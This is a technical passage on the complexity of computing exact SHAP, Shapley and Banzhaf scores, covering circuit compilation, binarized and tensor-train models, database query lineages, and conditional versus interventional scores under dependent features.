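Treewidth is defined by covering a graph with overlapping bags of variables and connecting the bags into a tree. Both ends of every edge must lie together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a cover is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any cover. The chain from A to E has the bags {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} and {D, E}, so its treewidth is 1. A ring has treewidth 2, a square grid with k nodes on each side has treewidth k, and a graph of n nodes that are all joined to each other has treewidth n − 1.

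A compiler can branch on all the variables in one bag. The clauses on different sides of the bag then share no variables, so the compiler can split them. What remains on each side depends only on the values in the bag, and a bag of w + 1 variables has 2^(w+1) combinations of values. With at most n bags, there are at most n × 2^(w+1) different parts to compile. Adnan Darwiche, who introduced SDDs in 2011, proved that a CNF with n variables and treewidth w has an SDD of size O(n × 2^w). For a fixed treewidth, the size is linear in the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, the bound is about a million at treewidth 10 and about 10^18 at treewidth 50.

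The bound can be far too high. An OR of n variables is a single clause, so its primal graph joins every pair of variables and has treewidth n − 1, but an ordered diagram for it needs only n nodes.

A bad variable order can produce a very large diagram even when a small one exists, as with the OR of 20 pairs. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so compilers use rules of thumb.

Some functions have no small diagram in any order. The hidden weighted bit function outputs the value of feature k, where k is the number of features equal to 1. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that all its ordered diagrams are exponentially large, although it has small free diagrams. In *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, Bova (2016) found functions that have small SDDs but whose ordered diagrams are all exponentially large. For d-DNNFs, hard cases come from expander graphs, which have few edges but stay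 well connected when a small number of nodes are removed. Turning each edge into a clause of two unnegated variables gives a short CNF whose d-DNNFs are all exponentially large.

No compiler can avoid the exponential worst case unless P equals NP, because a compiler that always ran in polynomial time would also make it possible to count satisfying assignments in polynomial time.

### A neural network as a formula

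In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) compiled a binarized neural network and computed its exact SHAP scores. In such a network, inputs and weights are −1 or 1. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Otherwise, a hidden neuron outputs −1 and the final neuron outputs 0.

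Because the weights are −1 or 1, an input adds 1 to a neuron's total if its sign matches its weight and subtracts 1 if it does not. With n inputs and bias b, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least (n − b)/2 inputs match. In Bertossi and León's small example, the first hidden neuron has the weights −1, −1 and 1 and the bias 0.16, so the threshold is 1.42 and at least two inputs must match. If we write −1 as 0, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of NOT x1, NOT x2 and x3 are true.

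The second hidden neuron requires at least two of the three inputs to be 0, and the third requires at least two to be 1. The final neuron outputs 1 if at least two of h1, h2 and NOT h3 are true. Since h3 is always the opposite of h2, the last two conditions are the same, and the output is simply h2. The entire network therefore computes

(NOT x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x3) AND (NOT x2 OR NOT x3)

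For larger networks, Bertossi and León build the formula for each neuron from a table. The entry for k and t states that at least t of the first k inputs match. This is true if at least t of the first k − 1 match, or if input k matches and so do at least t − 1 of the earlier ones. The program inserts the formulas of one layer into those of the next, converts them to CNF and simplifies them with a SAT solver, a program for finding satisfying assignments. PySDD then turns the final CNF into an SDD. For the small example, the SDD corresponds to the circuit

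(x1 AND NOT x2 AND NOT x3) OR (NOT x1 AND (NOT x2 OR (x2 AND NOT x3)))

For the instance (1,0,0) under the uniform distribution, the scoring algorithm for such circuits gives x1 a SHAP score of −1/6 and x2 and x3 scores of 1/3 each.

Bertossi and León's main experiment used the California Housing Prices dataset, which describes 20,640 blocks of houses from the 1990 census. They converted the data into 13 yes/no features, such as whether a block's median income is above average, and trained a network with 13 hidden neurons to predict whether its median house value is above average.

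| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Clauses in the simplified CNF | 2,391 |
| Treewidth | 12 |
| Nodes in the final circuit | 18,671 |
| Time from network to CNF | 1.3 hours |
| Time from CNF to circuit | 0.83 seconds |
| All scores for 100 instances, using the network as a black box | 7.7 hours |
| All scores for 100 instances, using the circuit | 4.2 minutes |

Both methods returned the same scores. Including compilation, the circuit was faster from about 17 instances onwards.

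The experiment shows that the procedure works, but its speedup depends on a slow baseline. Thirteen features have only 8,192 possible inputs. Once their outputs are stored, the direct method needs about 3^13, or 1.6 million, additions per instance, which a well-written program completes in a fraction of a second. The black-box program took 4.6 minutes per instance, and even the circuit took 2.5 seconds. The treewidth of 12 is the maximum for 13 variables, so the size guarantee was no help. The circuit was also larger than necessary, because every function of 13 features has an ordered diagram with at most 1,277 nodes, which converts to fewer than 4,000 gates.

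Converting the network to CNF was the slowest step because it avoided auxiliary variables. The usual encoding gives each neuron its own variable, which keeps the formula short. Bertossi and León rejected it because these variables would count as additional features, and removing them from the finished circuit might make its ORs non-deterministic. However, the ORs would remain deterministic because the inputs determine every neuron's output. If two branches of an OR could both be true for the same input after the removal, that input would have two different sets of neuron outputs, which is impossible. They could therefore have used the shorter encoding.

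### A network with 256 inputs

Compilation is more useful for networks with too many possible inputs to list. Shi and colleagues compiled networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, which have 2^256 possible inputs. The weights are real numbers, but every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so each neuron is a linear threshold classifier. They turned each neuron into an ordered diagram. For a neuron with n inputs, this takes O(n × 2^(n/2)) steps if the weights are arbitrary, or O(nW) steps if they are whole numbers, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. They then combined the diagrams into an SDD for the whole network.

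Shi and colleagues compiled a network that tells 0 from 1 with 98.74 per cent accuracy into an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. They used their diagrams to study robustness and sufficient reasons, not SHAP scores. An SDD is a deterministic and decomposable circuit, so the gradient method would need on the order of 28,735 × 256, or about 7 million, arithmetic steps to compute SHAP scores for all the pixels of an image.

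The architecture kept the diagrams small by giving each neuron few inputs. Neurons in the first layer take only 3 × 3 pixels, those in the second take 2 × 2 outputs of the first, and the final neuron takes nine inputs. Diagram size can still vary between networks with the same architecture. Two that were trained to distinguish 1 from 2, starting from different random weights, had SDDs of 1,298 and 203 nodes.

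The precision of the weights also affects compilation. For a single neuron connected to all 256 pixels, two digits of precision were enough for 98.6 per cent accuracy in telling 0 from 1. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory in all ten attempts.

### Scores from tensor networks

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, use matrix products instead of logical circuits. A tensor is a table with any number of indices. A classifier with n Boolean features is a tensor with n indices and 2^n entries. A tensor network represents such a table as a set of smaller tensors, combined by summing over shared indices, as in matrix multiplication.

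In a tensor train, the small tensors form a chain. Each feature has one matrix for the value 0 and one for the value 1, and multiplying the matrices that belong to an input gives the classifier's output. A decision tree can be written this way with one row and column per leaf labelled 1. For the example function, F = X1·X2 + X1·(1 − X2)·(1 − X3), the matrices are:

| Feature | Matrix for value 0 | Matrix for value 1 |
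|---|---|---|
| X1 | row (0, 0) | row (1, 1) |
| X2 | diagonal (0, 1) | diagonal (1, 0) |
| X3 | column (1, 1) | column (1, 0) |

To compute SHAP scores, we use the instance's matrix for each known feature and the average of the two matrices, weighted by their probabilities, for each unknown feature. If we multiply the matrix of a known feature by y and add it to the matrix for the unknown case, a single product covers all coalitions, and the power of y records their size. For the feature being scored, we subtract the unknown case from the known one. For X1, the instance (1,1,1) and the uniform distribution, the three factors are

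(1/2, 1/2), diagonal (1/2 + y, 1/2) and column (1 + y, 1/2)

Their product is 3/8 + (3/4)y + (1/2)y². Replacing 1, y and y² with the Shapley coefficients 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/6 = 5/12, as before.

Marzouk and colleagues write the coalition weights as a second tensor train instead of using powers of y. Its matrices encode the coalition's size and which feature is being scored, which takes about n² rows and columns. Their formula mistakenly gives a coalition that includes the scored feature the Shapley coefficient for the coalition's full size, when it should use the size without that feature. For the coalition of all n features, this would require the factorial of −1. Leaving the scored feature out of the size count corrects the formula and does not affect their theorems.

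A computer can multiply a chain of matrices in parallel by multiplying neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. A chain of 1,000 matrices takes ten rounds instead of 999 successive multiplications. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores for tensor trains is in NC², a class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input size. The same holds for decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles that output a sum. In practice, the number of processors limits the gain, since their bound includes a factor of n⁵, which is 10 billion for 100 features.

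For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, computing SHAP scores is #P-hard, because any CNF can be converted into one in polynomial time.

### Width and depth

Marzouk and colleagues also convert binarized neural networks into tensor trains. The computation required depends mainly on the width W, the largest number of neurons in a layer. The features are read one by one, and each neuron in the first layer needs a counter of matching inputs, which can stop at the number R required for the output 1. With W neurons, there are about R^W combinations of counter values. Once all features have been read, the counters determine the first layer's outputs, which have at most 2^W patterns. Running the rest of the network once for each pattern gives the final output. Additional layers make each run longer but do not add patterns.

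The total time is R^W times a polynomial in the number of features and layers. R is at most about n, so the time is polynomial for any fixed width, but the exponent grows with the width. If R is also bounded, increasing the width increases only the constant factor R^W.

Computing SHAP scores is #P-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, because such networks can represent any CNF with three variables per clause. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause gets a hidden neuron connected to its three variables, with weight 1 for an unnegated variable, −1 for a negated one, and a bias of 3/2. If at least one literal in the clause is true, the neuron's total input is at least 1 − 2 + 3/2 = 1/2, and otherwise it is −3/2. The final neuron outputs 1 only if all the hidden neurons do.

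The bound is useful only for very narrow networks. With 1,000 input variables and R = 500, a width of 3 gives 125 million combinations of counter values, and a width of 10 gives about 10^27. For Bertossi and León's network, with W = 13 and R around 7, the bound is about 10^11, but the network has only 8,192 possible inputs. The bound also does not account for local connections, which helped Shi and colleagues compile a network with 49 neurons in its first layer.

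### Networks in ordinary use

Neither compilation nor tensor trains can currently handle most neural networks in use, which have real-valued inputs, neurons with continuous outputs, and layers of hundreds or thousands of neurons. Even for small binary networks, success depends on the particular network, because no polynomial-time method works for all such networks unless P equals NP. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues examined nine questions about classifiers, including how many inputs a classifier accepts. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but none is tractable for binarized networks.

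A third method works directly on ordinary networks. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) divide the coalitions into groups and use neural network verification to find lower and upper bounds on a feature's marginal contribution within each group. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits the group according to whether another feature is present. The coalitions that contain r particular features and lack s − r others have a total Shapley weight of r!(s−r)!/(s+1)!, so the algorithm doesn't need to list them.

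In the plain game of the example function, the coalitions without X3 have a total weight of 1/2, and X1 contributes 1 to each of them. The coalitions with X3 also have a total weight of 1/2, and X1 contributes between 0 and 1 to each, so its score lies between 1/2 and 1. Splitting this second group by X2 gives the exact score. X1 contributes 1 to {X2, X3}, which has weight 1/3, and 0 to {X3}, which has weight 1/6, so its score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

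On networks trained on tabular data, Boetius and colleagues computed exact scores for up to 25 features, with a median time of 316 seconds per instance for 25 features. For a dataset with 60 features, their algorithm took 13 seconds to find bounds within 10 per cent of the network's output on either side, but it found no tight bounds on three datasets with fewer features. For an image classifier, it computed exact scores for 64 square patches in 34 seconds, treating each patch as a single feature and using an all-zeros baseline. This was possible because the output was constant over many coalitions.

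Evaluating all coalitions was faster than the bounding algorithm for up to about 20 features. With more features, the choice between the bounding algorithm and a compiled circuit depends partly on how many decisions need explaining. The bounding algorithm starts again for every instance, whereas a compiled circuit can be reused, provided the network is simple enough to compile.

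## Formulas that record database query answers

The largest published tests of exact Shapley and Banzhaf computation use formulas from databases instead of trained classifiers. Suppose a shop has tables of customers, orders and complaints, and a query asks whether any customer has both placed an order and filed a complaint. One customer, y1, has two orders, x1 and x2, and one complaint, z1, so the answer is yes. Two combinations of records produce it:

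(x1 AND y1 AND z1) OR (x2 AND y1 AND z1)

This formula is the answer's lineage. Each variable stands for a record, called a fact, and equals 1 if the record is in the database. Each term is a combination of records that is enough to produce the answer. A record's share in the answer is its Shapley or Banzhaf value in the plain game. The customer record and the complaint have Shapley values of 5/12 each, and the two orders have 1/12 each because either can replace the other. The normalized Banzhaf values are 3/8 each for the customer record and the complaint, and 1/8 for each order.

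If a query returns a list, such as the names of all these customers, each item has its own lineage. Users can also treat some records as fixed, meaning always present, so these records do not appear in the formula and receive no score.

### Easy and hard queries

We can write the shop's query as Customer(X), Order(X,Y), Complaint(X,Z), where X, Y and Z stand for a customer, an order and a complaint. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the sets of tables in which they occur are disjoint or one contains the other. Here X occurs in all three tables, Y only in Order and Z only in Complaint, so the query is hierarchical.

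In *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2021), Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues studied queries that join tables without using any table twice. They proved that, for a fixed query of this kind, computing Shapley or Banzhaf values takes polynomial time in the size of the database if the query is hierarchical and is #P-hard otherwise.

Hierarchical queries are easy because their lineages factor. The shop's lineage is an OR with one part for each customer: the customer record AND an OR of that customer's orders AND an OR of that customer's complaints. Different customers share no records, so the parts are independent and every record occurs once. Such a formula converts directly into a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

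The query Customer(X), Bought(X,Y), Recalled(Y), which asks whether any customer has bought a recalled product, is not hierarchical. X occurs in Customer and Bought, Y occurs in Bought and Recalled, and neither set contains the other. If we treat the purchases as fixed, each purchase of a recalled product adds a term that joins one customer and one product. Suppose customer A bought product P, and customer B bought P and Q. The lineage is

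(A AND P) OR (B AND P) OR (B AND Q)

As with other DNFs of two-variable terms, the inputs that make the formula false are the independent sets of a graph, here the graph of purchases. Every bipartite graph (one whose nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups) is the graph of some list of purchases. Counting independent sets is #P-hard even for bipartite graphs.

The number of independent sets can be computed from one Banzhaf value, that of an added customer who bought every recalled product. This customer changes the answer from no to yes exactly when the other records form an independent set that includes at least one product. The customer's Banzhaf value is therefore the number of independent sets minus 2^c, where c is the number of original customers. In the example, there are eight independent sets and two original customers, so the value is 8 − 4 = 4.

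For the Shapley value, we can use the reduction by OR-substitution. Replacing a customer with several copies who made the same purchases is an OR-substitution, and the result is still a lineage of the same query. The same holds for products, so the class is closed under OR-substitution and the theorem of Kara and colleagues applies.

Abramovich and colleagues (2023) proved that ranking records is also hard. For non-hierarchical queries without repeated tables, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide which of two records has the higher Banzhaf value unless a fast approximation scheme exists for counting independent sets in bipartite graphs, and most researchers believe that none does. The proof compares the added customer with a second one, who bought m products, each also bought by one other customer, a different one for each product. The first customer's value is at most the second's exactly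 when the number of independent sets is at most 2^c × (3/2)^m, so trying different values of m determines that number to within a factor of 3/2. Applying the same procedure to k separate copies of the graph estimates the kth power of the number, and taking the kth root makes the error as small as desired when k is large enough.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) responds to the hardness by proposing a different measure, based on the Shapley value, that can be computed in polynomial time for every union of conjunctive queries. This class includes both of the shop's queries.

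### Exact values and guaranteed intervals

Abramovich and colleagues tested their algorithms on 301 queries to the databases IMDB (film data), TPC-H (a business benchmark), and Academic. They used ProvSQL, an extension of the PostgreSQL database system, to construct a lineage for every answer. They removed sums and other aggregates from the TPC-H queries.

| Database | Queries | Lineages | Variables, average | Variables, maximum |
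|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 92 | 7,865 | 79 | 6,027 |
| IMDB | 197 | 986,030 | 25 | 27,993 |
| TPC-H | 12 | 165 | 1,918 | 139,095 |

The exact algorithm, ExaBan, compiles the lineage into a decomposition tree. Abramovich and colleagues compared it with an earlier Shapley program, which uses a standard d-DNNF compiler and which they adapted to Banzhaf values. Each program had one hour to compute the values of all the variables in a lineage. ExaBan solved every lineage that the earlier program solved, and 77 per cent of the 16,239 IMDB lineages on which that program failed. One reason is that the earlier program must first convert each lineage from DNF to CNF, which can make it much larger.

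ExaBan solved 99.6 per cent of the IMDB lineages, but most of these are small. It almost always finished within a few seconds on lineages with fewer than 200 variables, but it finished within the hour on only 25 per cent of those with 1,600 to 3,200 variables.

A second algorithm, AdaBan, returns an interval that is certain to contain the Banzhaf value. It starts by bounding the number of satisfying assignments. Keeping only terms that share no variables gives a lower bound, and deleting all but one occurrence of each variable gives an upper bound. The first lineage above has 3 satisfying assignments among the 16 settings of its four variables. The lower-bound formula, x1 AND y1 AND z1, has 2, and the upper-bound formula, (x1 AND y1 AND z1) OR x2, has 9. Bounds on #F[x:=1] and #F[x:=0] then give an interval for the Banzhaf value of x.

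AdaBan narrows the interval by splitting the formula further, and can stop long before the decomposition tree is complete. With an error limit of 10 per cent, for example, it can stop when the interval runs from 900 to 1,100, because 990 is within 10 per cent of every number in it. With this limit, AdaBan solved 74 per cent of the lineages with 1,600 to 3,200 variables. It can still take exponential time in the worst case.

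Random sampling with 50 samples per variable was slower than ExaBan on more than 99 per cent of the lineages. On average, it found 87 per cent of the ten highest-ranked records for Academic, 90 per cent for IMDB and 34 per cent for TPC-H. A ranking algorithm based on AdaBan's intervals found nearly all of them.

Karmakar and colleagues (2024) implemented their algorithm for expected scores in ProvSQL itself. The algorithm allows for records that may be wrong or missing, and their experiments on a standard benchmark showed that it was feasible in practice. ProvSQL's documentation describes functions that return the Shapley or Banzhaf values of all the records behind an answer. In one example, the answers are suspects, and the scores measure how much each witness contributed to each answer.

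### Merging interchangeable records

In 2025, Abramovich and colleagues sped up the computation by merging variables with the same role before compiling. Their method uses two rules, which we can apply to (x1 AND y1 AND z1) OR (x2 AND y1 AND z1).

1. If variables occur in exactly the same terms, replace them with one variable that stands for their AND. Replacing y1 and z1 with v gives (x1 AND v) OR (x2 AND v).
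2. If variables occur in terms that are otherwise identical, replace them with one variable that stands for their OR. Replacing x1 and x2 with w gives w AND v.

Applying the first rule again reduces the formula to a single variable, which stands for (x1 OR x2) AND (y1 AND z1). Every record occurs once in this expression, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are easy to compute. The second rule is an OR-substitution in reverse.

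Merging does not always reduce a lineage to one variable. In an example with film data, the query asks whether Quentin Tarantino was nominated for a best-director award for a film with an actor from a given list. The lineage has ten terms with two award records, d1 and d2, three actors, a1 to a3, and two films, m2 and m3. Merging d1 with d2 into D, and a1 with a3 into A, leaves three terms:

(D AND A AND m3) OR (D AND A AND m2) OR (D AND a2 AND m3)

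No more variables can be merged, but D occurs in every term, so the compiler can factor it out. It then branches on A, handling its two actors, Brad Pitt and Zoë Bell, at once. After each branch, it looks for new groups to merge, because fixing a variable can make others interchangeable. Pitt and Bell appear in both films, and each has a normalized Banzhaf value of 3/16, twice that of the third actor, who appears in only one.

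The 2025 system combines merging with the gradient method described earlier, which computes the values of all variables at once. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each method finished every lineage, with a limit of one hour per lineage.

| Method | Academic | IMDB | TPC-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, exact, earlier system | 98.9 | 81.7 | 58.3 |
| Banzhaf, within 10 per cent, earlier system | 98.9 | 87.8 | 75.0 |
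| Banzhaf, exact, 2025 system | 100.0 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Shapley, exact, earlier system | 97.8 | 65.5 | 50.0 |
| Shapley, exact, 2025 system | 97.8 | 87.3 | 58.3 |

On the lineages that ExaBan could solve, the new system cut the average time for Banzhaf values from 2.07 to 0.004 seconds for Academic, from 1.58 to 0.007 seconds for IMDB, and from 4.23 to 0.04 seconds for TPC-H. These speed-ups of roughly 500, 200 and 100 times come mainly from the hard cases. The median time for IMDB fell only from 2 milliseconds to 1. For Shapley values, the average time for IMDB fell from 3.35 to 0.07 seconds, but the median rose from 3 to 6 milliseconds.

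It is unclear how much merging contributes to each part of this improvement. The paper's introduction credits merging with making compilation over 100 times faster and the decomposition trees over 10 times smaller, but the experiments section swaps the two factors. The gradient method made the computation more than 100 times faster on average for lineages with over 1,600 variables.

Shapley values still take longer to compute than Banzhaf values. Constructing the lineages and computing Banzhaf values took longer than running the query for 27 per cent of queries, compared with 57 per cent for Shapley values.

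The 2025 system also handles queries that return a number. A sum or count is a weighted sum of lineages, so by linearity its scores are the same weighted sum of the lineages' scores. Because a maximum is not a sum, the algorithm has to count assignments separately for each possible result. In tests with artificial aggregates added to the IMDB queries, the system computed Banzhaf values for 95 per cent of the sums but only 62 per cent of the maxima.

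### When the two values rank records differently

Shapley and Banzhaf values usually rank records in a similar order. Abramovich and colleagues report that the two "tend to agree" in earlier experiments on query answering. This is partly because, in almost every lineage, one record occurs in all or nearly all terms. If a record occurs in every term, no coalition without it can produce the answer, so no other record can have a higher value under either measure.

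The rankings can differ even for the shop's hierarchical query. In an example adapted from the 2023 paper to the shop, one customer has three orders and three complaints, and another has two orders and eight complaints. The database has 18 records, including the two customer records.

| Customer | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 orders, 3 complaints | 62,867 | 0.2723 |
| 2 orders, 8 complaints | 60,435 | 0.2766 |

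The second customer has 16 pairs of an order and a complaint and the first has nine, so the second customer's record changes the answer for more of the small coalitions. The first customer's record changes it for more of the coalitions with eight or more members, because a random coalition is less likely to miss all three of the first customer's orders than both of the second's. The Shapley value gives small coalitions more weight than the Banzhaf value does, so it ranks the second customer's record above the first's, the reverse of the Banzhaf ranking. The two records differ by only about 4 per cent in Banzhaf value and 2 per cent in Shapley value.

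In *Attribution Score Alignment in Explainable Data Management*, Azua and Bertossi (2025) study which queries lead to compatible rankings. They compare the Shapley and Banzhaf values with two other scores, causal responsibility and the causal effect.

### How lineages differ from learned classifiers

The lineages in these experiments contain no negation, so adding a record never makes an answer disappear. A record's contributions therefore cannot cancel each other out, as a feature's contributions can in a learned classifier. This means that a record with a value of zero is irrelevant to the answer.

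The terms of a lineage are also short. A query that joins three tables produces terms of at most three variables, however large the database is. This is why Shapley values have an FPRAS for the lineages of a fixed query. But a path in a decision tree can test dozens of features, and writing a neural network as a DNF may require very many terms.

Finally, lineages have a lot of symmetry, because a table can contain thousands of records that play the same role. In TPC-H, so many records tied that finding the top three with certainty took longer than computing all the values exactly. A classifier's features usually measure different things and have different effects, so merging helps only when some are interchangeable, like the guarantor and the clean record in the lender's points rule.

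Exact values are hard to compute even for lineages when the terms overlap heavily. Abramovich and colleagues measured overlap by the largest number h such that at least h variables each occur in at least h terms. Their earlier programs solved no lineage with h above 53, while the 2025 system solved some with h = 120. A classifier written as a DNF in which 200 features each occur in 200 terms would have h = 200.

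## Classifiers whose input features are dependent

Most fast algorithms for SHAP scores assume independent features, but real features are often dependent. For example, applicants with a steady job may find a guarantor more easily. When features are dependent, there are two ways to fill in the unknown ones, and they can give different scores. For some classifiers, computing the scores takes polynomial time with one method and is #P-hard with the other.

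### Conditional and interventional scores

Let e be the instance, S a coalition, and z a random input from the chosen distribution. The conditional worth of S is the one in the definition of the SHAP score:

v(S) = E[F(z) | z agrees with e on S]

The interventional worth draws z from the whole distribution and then overwrites the features in S with their values from e:

v(S) = E[F(e on S, z elsewhere)]

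When the features are independent, knowing the values in S does not change the distribution of the other features, so the two definitions agree. A baseline game is the interventional game of a distribution with only one possible input.

The six-row dataset from the discussion of TreeSHAP shows the difference. It contains (0,0) and (1,1) twice each, and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. Suppose the classifier outputs X1 and ignores X2, and the instance is (1,1).

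| Variant | Worth of ∅ | {X1} | {X2} | {X1, X2} | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Conditional scores reflect what we learn about the output from a feature's value. Knowing that X2 = 1 raises the probability of X1 = 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, so X2 gets a positive conditional score although the classifier doesn't use it. If the two features were always equal, each would get 1/4. Interventional scores reflect how the classifier uses a feature, so X2 gets zero. However, computing them combines values from different inputs and may require evaluating the classifier on impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

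### Hard scores for a one-feature classifier

In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature X0 influences all the others, which are independent of each other once X0 is known. A disease and its symptoms are a typical example. Conditional probabilities are easy to compute in such a distribution, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that deciding whether the conditional score of X0 exceeds a given number is NP-hard, even if the classifier just outputs X0.

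Their proof hides a threshold rule in the distribution. It starts from whole numbers k_1, …, k_n with total 2c and asks whether some subset adds up to c. Each number k_i becomes a feature X_i, and observing X_i = 1 multiplies the odds of X0 = 1 by e^(m·k_i), where m is large. The initial odds are e^(−m(c + 1/2)). After observing the features in S, the odds are therefore

e^(m × (sum of the numbers in S − c − 1/2))

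X0 is then almost certainly 1 if the sum exceeds c, and almost certainly 0 otherwise. The conditional worth of S is therefore almost the same as its worth in a weighted voting game with quota c + 1.

Each subset has the same Shapley coefficient as its complement. Exactly one of their two sums exceeds c, unless both equal c. In that case neither does, which raises the score of X0 above 1/2. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which split into {1, 2} and {3}, the score is 7/12 up to a tiny error. For 1, 2 and 5, which can't be split into two sets with equal sums, it is 1/2.

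The score exceeds 1/2 by half the sum of the Shapley coefficients of all solutions. If all solutions have the same size, as in the reduction of Deng and Papadimitriou, they have the same coefficient, so we can compute the number of solutions from the score. Computing the score is therefore #P-hard.

However, the proof needs extreme probabilities. As with threshold rules, the problem is hard only for numbers with many digits, and if k_i has 20 digits, e^(m·k_i) has more than 10^19 digits. The reduction therefore takes polynomial time only if the distribution is described by log-odds rather than by probabilities written as fractions. The proof contains no discussion of this condition.

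### Scores from a dataset

The empirical distribution of a dataset with m rows gives each row probability 1/m. At most m distinct inputs have nonzero probability, and computing a conditional expectation takes one pass over the data. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing conditional scores under this distribution is still #P-hard, again even for classifiers that output a single feature. Their proof does not need extreme probabilities.

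Suppose a dataset has the rows (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) for the features X0, X1 and X2. The classifier outputs X0, and the instance is the first row. The worth of a coalition without X0 is 1 divided by the number of rows that match the instance on the coalition's features.

| Coalition | Matching rows | Worth | Sets of matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3 | 1/3 | 8 |
| {X1} | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
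| {X2} | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| {X1, X2} | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 18, the number of ways to choose a set of rows and a subset of the columns X1 and X2 so that every chosen row has a 1 in every chosen column. This is also the number of satisfying assignments of a CNF with a variable U_i for each row, a variable V_j for each column, and a clause U_i OR V_j for each 0 in the data. Here the CNF is (U2 OR V2) AND (U3 OR V1). Each choice of rows and columns corresponds to the satisfying assignment that sets their variables to 0 and all others to 1. A dataset can produce any bipartite graph of clauses in this way, so counting these assignments is #P-hard.

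The score of X0 depends on the same numbers of matching rows but combines them into one value, 7/18. The proof separates them by adding rows and columns to the dataset. Adding r rows of 1s changes the worth of a coalition that matched ℓ rows from 1/ℓ to 1/(ℓ + r), and adding columns changes the Shapley coefficients. The scores from enough such datasets give linear equations for the number of coalitions of each size that match ℓ rows, and these numbers determine the count.

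For the same dataset and classifier, the interventional scores are trivial: 2/3 for X0 and 0 for the other features.

### Markov chains

Conditional scores are easier to compute if the known features split the distribution into independent parts. In a Markov chain, the features have an order, and each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proved that conditional SHAP scores under such a distribution can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, DNFs in which no two terms can be true together, and weighted automata. A weighted automaton computes its output as a product of matrices, like a tensor train, but uses the same matrix for a given value at every position, so it can read sequences of any length.

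Computing a conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the known values. In a Markov chain, that probability is a product with one factor for the first known feature and one for each step from a known feature to the next known one. An automaton that reads the features in order can therefore divide by one factor at a time, storing only the last known feature. Under naive Bayes, the known features jointly determine the odds of X0, so the division does not split up this way.

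For the example function F = X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3), suppose X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X2 equals X1 with probability 2/3, and X3 equals X2 with probability 2/3. The scores for the instance (1,1,1) are as follows.

| Distribution and variant | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 | 5/8 |
| Markov chain, interventional | 11/27 | 13/54 | −5/54 | 5/9 |
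| Markov chain, conditional | 101/270 | 53/270 | −2/135 | 5/9 |

The conditional score of X3 is close to zero. If we know only that X3 = 1, then X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 become more likely. This exactly offsets the direct effect of X3, so the expected output stays at 4/9.

The algorithm of Marzouk and de la Higuera requires all the chain's probabilities to be positive. It extends to chains in which each feature depends on a small number of predecessors. Their paper leaves open whether it also extends to deterministic and decomposable circuits.

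### Hidden Markov models and tensor trains

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state follows a Markov chain, and each feature depends only on the current state. If the probabilities may differ from one feature to the next, these models include all the distributions discussed so far. The state is the value of X0 for a naive Bayes distribution and the row number for a dataset, and in both cases it never changes. Computing conditional scores under hidden Markov models is therefore #P-hard even for decision trees.

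*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* proves that interventional scores under these models take polynomial time to compute for decision trees, ensembles that sum the outputs of their trees, linear regression and weighted automata. Baseline scores, which need no distribution, also take polynomial time for these classifiers.

The interventional variant is easier because it involves no division. Suppose that a feature has the matrices A_0 and A_1 in the distribution and B_0 and B_1 in the classifier, one for each value. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B combines two matrices so that multiplying the combined matrices carries out both matrix products at once. If the feature is unknown, distribution and classifier use the same random value. If it is known, the classifier uses its value e from the instance, while the distribution still covers both values:

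unknown: A_0 ⊗ B_0 + A_1 ⊗ B_1

known: (A_0 + A_1) ⊗ B_e

The rest of the computation is the same as for tensor trains with independent features. The matrix sizes multiply, so combining 100 hidden states with a tree that has 50 leaves labelled 1 requires matrices with 5,000 rows.

The same construction works for any distribution written as a tensor train, whose matrices can also contain negative numbers. The results described earlier from Marzouk and colleagues, for tensor trains, decision trees, linear models and ensembles that output a sum, hold for interventional scores under any such distribution. These results also cover linear recurrent networks.

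For a decision tree, the complexity of the two variants compares as follows.

| Distribution | Conditional scores | Interventional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | polynomial | polynomial |
| Markov chain | polynomial | polynomial |
| Naive Bayes | NP-hard, if given by log-odds | polynomial, if given by fractions |
| Dataset | #P-hard | polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model | #P-hard | polynomial |
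| Tensor train | #P-hard | polynomial |

The two variants are identical when features are independent, so the interventional variant does not help with classifiers that are already hard in that case, such as voting forests and most neural networks.

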